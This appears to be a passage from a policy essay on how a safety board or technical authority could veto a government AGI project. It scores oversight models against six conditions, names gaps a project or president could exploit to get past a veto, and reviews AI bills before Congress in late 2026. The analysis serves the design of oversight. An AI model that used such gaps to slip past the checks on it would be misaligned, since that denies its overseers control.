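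An AI authority would also lack the admirals' long experience with one type of machine, because each new AI model can have abilities that surprise its developers. Like the Navy, which builds a prototype on land, the authority could first run the model on isolated computers, with fake data and no connection to the project's real work. If the authority still refused to approve the model, the secretaries in charge of the project could agree to remove its director, and the president could tell them to do so.

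Hastings-Woodhouse's board would resemble the licensing commission, but it would oversee only one project and have better information from inside it. A separate risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe before the board voted. If two of the five members were worried about the test records, the model would stay off.

### The scores

The table assumes that Congress has given each model's AGI safety body roughly the powers its nuclear counterpart has today. The scores are judgments of each model against the six conditions of a veto.

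| Condition | Self-regulation | Licensing | Advisory board | Technical authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | No: the project can reverse its own decision | Yes: using the model without approval would be illegal | No: the project may reject advice | Partly: orders bind the project's staff, but the secretaries can overrule them |
| No work without prior approval | Partly: managers can waive internal reviews | Yes: the model stays off | No: the model runs during the dispute | Yes: the authority controls the steps before use |
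| Access to the facts | Yes: the reviewers work inside the project | Yes: the project gets no approval without evidence | Partly: it has a legal right, but officials have refused to honor it | Yes: it sees the work every day |
| Secure membership | No: managers can move or dismiss the reviewers | Partly: the project can't dismiss members, but the president probably can | No: a president can leave seats empty at no cost to the project | Partly: the director has a long term, but the secretaries can end it |
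| Its own experts and money | Partly: it has experts, but the developers control their budget | Partly: it has its own budget, but few AI experts are free to join | Partly: it has a small staff and yearly funding | Yes: it chooses and trains its own people |
| No way round | No: the director can waive a refusal | No: exemptions and copies offer several routes | No: rejecting the advice is enough | Partly: it controls the project, but not copies elsewhere |

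Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a project needs only one gap to get past a veto. The technical authority does not fail outright on any criterion, and licensing fails on only one, whether a project can get around it. A technical authority knows the work and can act quickly, but its superiors can overrule it. A licensing commission is harder to overrule, but it is slower and easier to fool.

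The combination that scores best therefore has both an internal and an external check. A chief safety engineer inside the project, with no responsibility for the schedule, would control what each model may do and could stop it immediately. Each large training run and internal deployment would need approval from an outside board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. The engineer would report to the board as well as to the project's director, so the board would not depend on managers for its information. The board would also need its own computers and testers.

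Congress could prevent most ways around this by applying the rules to the model instead of the agency. A law could bar any federal agency or contractor from spending money to run a model above a set level of capability, or any copy of it, without the board's approval. Improved versions would need new approval. Each approval should also expire after a few months, even if a renewal is pending, whereas a reactor license can stay in force while the NRC considers renewing it. A president who left the board's seats empty would then lose the use of existing models when their approvals expired.

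That last rule could also be abused, because a hostile Senate could shut down the project by refusing to confirm anyone, perhaps while a rival was catching up. Congress could answer the race objection by letting the president override a refusal by the board for 30 days. The president would have to do so in writing and notify congressional leaders, and any extension would require a new law. Exemptions in federal waste law work in a similar way, except that the president can renew them without Congress. The risk of an override is that a model can do irreversible harm in 30 days. Without one, however, a president who believed the country was about to lose the race might dismiss the board instead, which would remove its check on the project permanently.

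The president is the weakest point of this combination. He or she would want the project to succeed, choose the board's members and probably be able to dismiss them. The four-vote rule and the party limit would be obstacles, but a president could overcome them. The secretaries who appoint the safety engineer also work for the president. A president could also claim that the commander in chief may use a military model whatever the board decides.

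### The bills before Congress

In December 2026 Congress was considering three major bills on the most advanced AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government could do | Status |
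|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Require approval before an advanced model's release | Schiff announced it on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external deployment | Set binding standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
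| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Revised version of a July bill |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the NRC's licensing. Schiff had already praised placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. But licensing models at release would do little about one that its developers used only internally, so the SAFE AI Act is a better starting point for regulating an AGI project. It would let CAISI require meaningful human oversight of AI development, and Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

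Government testing may also suit this work better than private testing. There are only about five frontier companies, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private testing industry built from scratch. The independence argument is weaker for a government project, because the testers and developers would both work for the president.

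The SAFE AI Act's worst problem is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt models almost immediately, but until the rest took effect, the government could only stop work already under way, which helps only if officials notice the danger in time. An earlier bill from Representative Ted Lieu and others has the same limit. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports.

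The industry is also trying to influence the scope of any blocking power. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

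Probably none of the three bills would bind a project run by the government itself. Their backers present them as rules for companies. Jacobs introduced hers by saying that "no industry gets to police itself". The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* would oversee frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", which describes a company selling a model much better than a secret laboratory that sells nothing. According to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the July bill tied coverage to large investments in AI research. A contractor building AGI for the government might meet that condition, but the agency that hired it might not count as a developer. Courts generally presume that a law regulating a "person" excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise.

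*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would come closer to covering the government's own work, because it would require independent tests of AI before deployment in high-risk military and intelligence missions. But the penalties it describes are for companies that hide risks, and it does not specify who could stop an agency that ignored a bad test result.

Even if Congress extended one of the bills to federal projects, the Commerce Secretary would be an odd choice of regulator. The president can fire the secretary, who would have to forbid the Defense or Energy Department to use a model that the president wanted. State laws would not be a substitute unless Congress let states regulate federal AI projects, as it let them regulate hazardous waste at federal facilities.
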